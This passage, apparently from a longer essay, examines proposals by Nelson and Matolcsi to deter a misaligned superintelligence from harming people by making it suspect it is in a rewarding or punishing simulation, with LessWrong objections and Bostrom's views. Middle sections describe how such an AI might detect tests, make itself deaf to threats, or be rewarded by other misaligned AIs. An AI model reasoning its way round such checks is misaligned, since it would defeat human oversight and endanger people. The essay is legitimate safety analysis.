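The 0.1% threshold depends on a test being able to give the AI what it wants. Commenters in *Rolf Nelson how to deter a rogue AI by using your*, a LessWrong discussion, objected that an AI that wanted real paperclips might place no value on simulated ones. It could reason that it should use the whole Earth in case it was in the real world, since nothing it did in a simulation would matter. Deterrence might then work only on AIs with limited goals, such as finishing a particular calculation.

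David Matolcsi offers a way around this in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He proposes that if people build an aligned superintelligence, they should use part of their wealth to simulate civilisations on the verge of building AI. When a simulated AI takes over and spares its people, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, while an AI that harmed people would get at most a server to run on.

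For an AI that values every planet equally, sparing the Earth costs one planet if it is in the real world and earns ten if it is in a simulation. Restraint pays if

10*q* > 1 − *q*, or *q* > 1/11,

which is about 9%. This is much higher than Nelson's 0.1%, because an AI that ignores the offer loses only ten planets and not everything it values.

The AI would have to estimate *q* from how often civilisations succeed and how many simulations they run. Suppose 1% of civilisations succeed, the other 99% lose control to a misaligned AI, and each successful one has 100 planets to give away.

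| Simulations run by each successful civilisation | Planets paid per simulation | Chance that the AI is in a simulation | Expected gain from sparing people, in planets | Expected cost, in planets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10 | about 9.2% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | about 91% | 0.091 | 0.090 |

In every row, the AI gains slightly more than it gives up. This AI cares only about the total amount it is given, as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pointed out in the comments on Matolcsi's post. An AI that mainly wanted to survive would care much more about the chance of being in a simulation, so Matolcsi would still run many simulations.

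Earth might also be worth more to an AI than one planet's resources, because an AI in a hurry could want to turn it into a factory for spacecraft. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that every year of delay in expanding into space puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. Ten planets would not make up for that loss, but three galaxies are only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Matolcsi thinks enough people would contribute to make up for such a delay.

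Soares doubted that the successful civilisations had enough resources for the offer. If people could have survived only by winning 75 fair coin tosses in a row, survivors would be so rare that all their matter could hardly secure a single star for the rest. Matolcsi replied that the resources could come from any civilisation similar enough to ours to have had the same worry, not only from people saved by luck at the last moment. After further discussion, Soares accepted that misaligned AIs should take such an offer if the simulations were convincing.

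### Watchers who want opposite things

An AI that took simulators seriously would have to consider every kind, including those who might reward it for using the Earth as efficiently as possible. Soares sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for kindness to people. Nelson's 2012 list includes the possibility that other simulation arguments would outweigh this one and make the AI's behaviour unpredictable.

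In Nelson's example, suppose there is a 1% chance of a watcher who shuts the AI off for harming people and a 1% chance of one who shuts it off for sparing them. The two threats cancel, and the AI does whatever it would have done with no watcher. But if the chance of the hostile watcher is only 0.5%, sparing people is worth about 0.994 to the AI and harming them 0.99. For sparing people to be the better choice, the kind watcher needs to be more likely than the hostile one by just under 0.1 percentage points. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate such strange possibilities that precisely, and a small error could reverse the answer.

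Among the possible watchers, Matolcsi singles out the descendants of a civilisation like ours. He thinks they would have a special reason to simulate the moment when such a civilisation builds AI, and that some of them would want to protect people in less fortunate worlds. He published his proposal partly so that a future AI would find it and take it as evidence that such protectors exist.

A commenter answered that an AI could use the same method. After taking over the universe, it could run its own simulations and reward the young AIs that had ignored human interests. If misaligned AIs win far more often than people do, they could run far more simulations. Matolcsi replied that the reward would use most of the resources. Many people would give up several planets to save one inhabited Earth, but an AI that valued all planets equally would not give up more than one to gain one.

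### What the AI could find out

An AI might not stay uncertain about whether it is in a simulation. Suppose it starts out thinking there is an even chance that it is, then makes three independent observations that are each ten times likelier in the real world. The probability that it is in a simulation falls to 1 in 1,001, and in Nelson's example the AI no longer benefits from restraint. Settling other star systems could provide such evidence, since simulators might not bother to create so much detail.

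Matolcsi's simulators would therefore reward an AI only if it changed its code early so that neither it nor its successors could ever harm people on Earth. An AI that first tried to find out whether it was in a simulation would fail the test. An AI that made the change and then found itself in the real world could conquer the rest of the universe, but its commitment would still protect the Earth.

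An AI might realise earlier that it is being tested. Matolcsi agrees that people could not build a convincing enough simulation with present technology, but expects that a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies could. Such simulators could alter what the AI perceives and even how it thinks. An AI that had never been outside a simulation also wouldn't know how much detail to expect from reality. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* describes hypothetical simulators who go further and remove evidence of the outside world from mathematics and logic themselves.

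Or the AI could make itself unable to understand the threat before it looked at the world. According to a commenter on Nelson's idea, this would pay if

*P*ᵦ × *P*ₙ > *P*₉,

where *P*ᵦ is its chance of success if it uses up the Earth, *P*₉ is its chance if it spares the Earth, and *P*ₙ is the chance that nobody is simulating it. If using up the Earth raises its chance of success from 98% to 99%, making itself deaf to threats pays only if it is about 99% sure that it is in the real world. That assumes the simulators would punish a deaf AI too. If they gave up on AIs they couldn't influence, deafness would have no cost.

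Some decision theorists think a rational AI would refuse to give in to threats as a matter of policy, because giving in invites more of them. For this reason, and because he thinks torture would be wrong, Matolcsi relies on rewards. He wants even an uncooperative AI to be better off than if nobody had created it. He admits that his concern for the AI's welfare leaves a loophole, because a constantly miserable AI could conclude that no kind simulator would have made it and that it could therefore safely kill everyone.

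### Whether anyone would keep the promise

The simulators would have little reason to provide the reward once they were safe. Matolcsi writes that if he and his friends survived, he might decide after a million years that ten planets were too much to give up for strangers in other worlds. He wanted to commit himself in advance, but the computer scientist Wei Dai replied that nobody today can bind people in the distant future. Dai compared such a commitment to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books if he ever becomes rich.

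Matolcsi answered that a rich adult might well honour the vow if it covered only one hundred-millionth of his money. Dai thought even that share might seem large to people who had better uses for every planet. But the AI doesn't need to be certain that the simulators would keep their word. A 50% chance that they would break it would halve the expected reward, and they could offset that by promising twice as much.

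They might also decide that the simulations were wrong, because convincing ones could contain people who suffered, including victims of the AIs that failed the test. Matolcsi would prefer to use actors from outside the simulation or human figures without consciousness. If neither was possible, he would give everyone in the simulation an afterlife good enough to make them glad to have existed. Nelson's list of possible failures includes a future society that forbids such simulations altogether.

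### Norms that may not favour people

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom suggests that simulators could themselves live in a simulation, so no one at any level could be sure that nobody was simulating them. Each would have a reason to treat those below it as it hoped to be treated by those above. Knowing that others had this reason would strengthen its own, which Bostrom calls "a truly virtuous circle". An AI that had conquered the Earth might spare people because something stronger could one day judge how it treated the weak.

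But this depends on the unseen powers caring about the weak, and Bostrom's later paper is much less reassuring. He warns that insisting on human norms at all costs could be arrogant, and he leaves open how much weight these powers would give to people's interests. They might give a vote to each person, each civilisation or each unit of energy, and in the last case eight billion people would have almost no influence. Their norms might also mainly protect them from one another, as did the rules of the European powers that divided Africa.

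The host might even prefer a misaligned AI. In one case Bostrom considers, the host consists mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control and ended up with the same goal, and they might welcome another AI that shared it. If such failures instead produce AIs that have competing goals and want unlimited resources, the host might prefer that people solve alignment. Human wants are comparatively modest, since most people would rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred.

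That preference would protect people only if alignment were the easiest way to get an AI that needs few resources. Bostrom notes that building such an AI could be easier than building one fully aligned with human wishes. An AI content with one galaxy of paperclips might be acceptable to the host even if it used the Earth as raw material.
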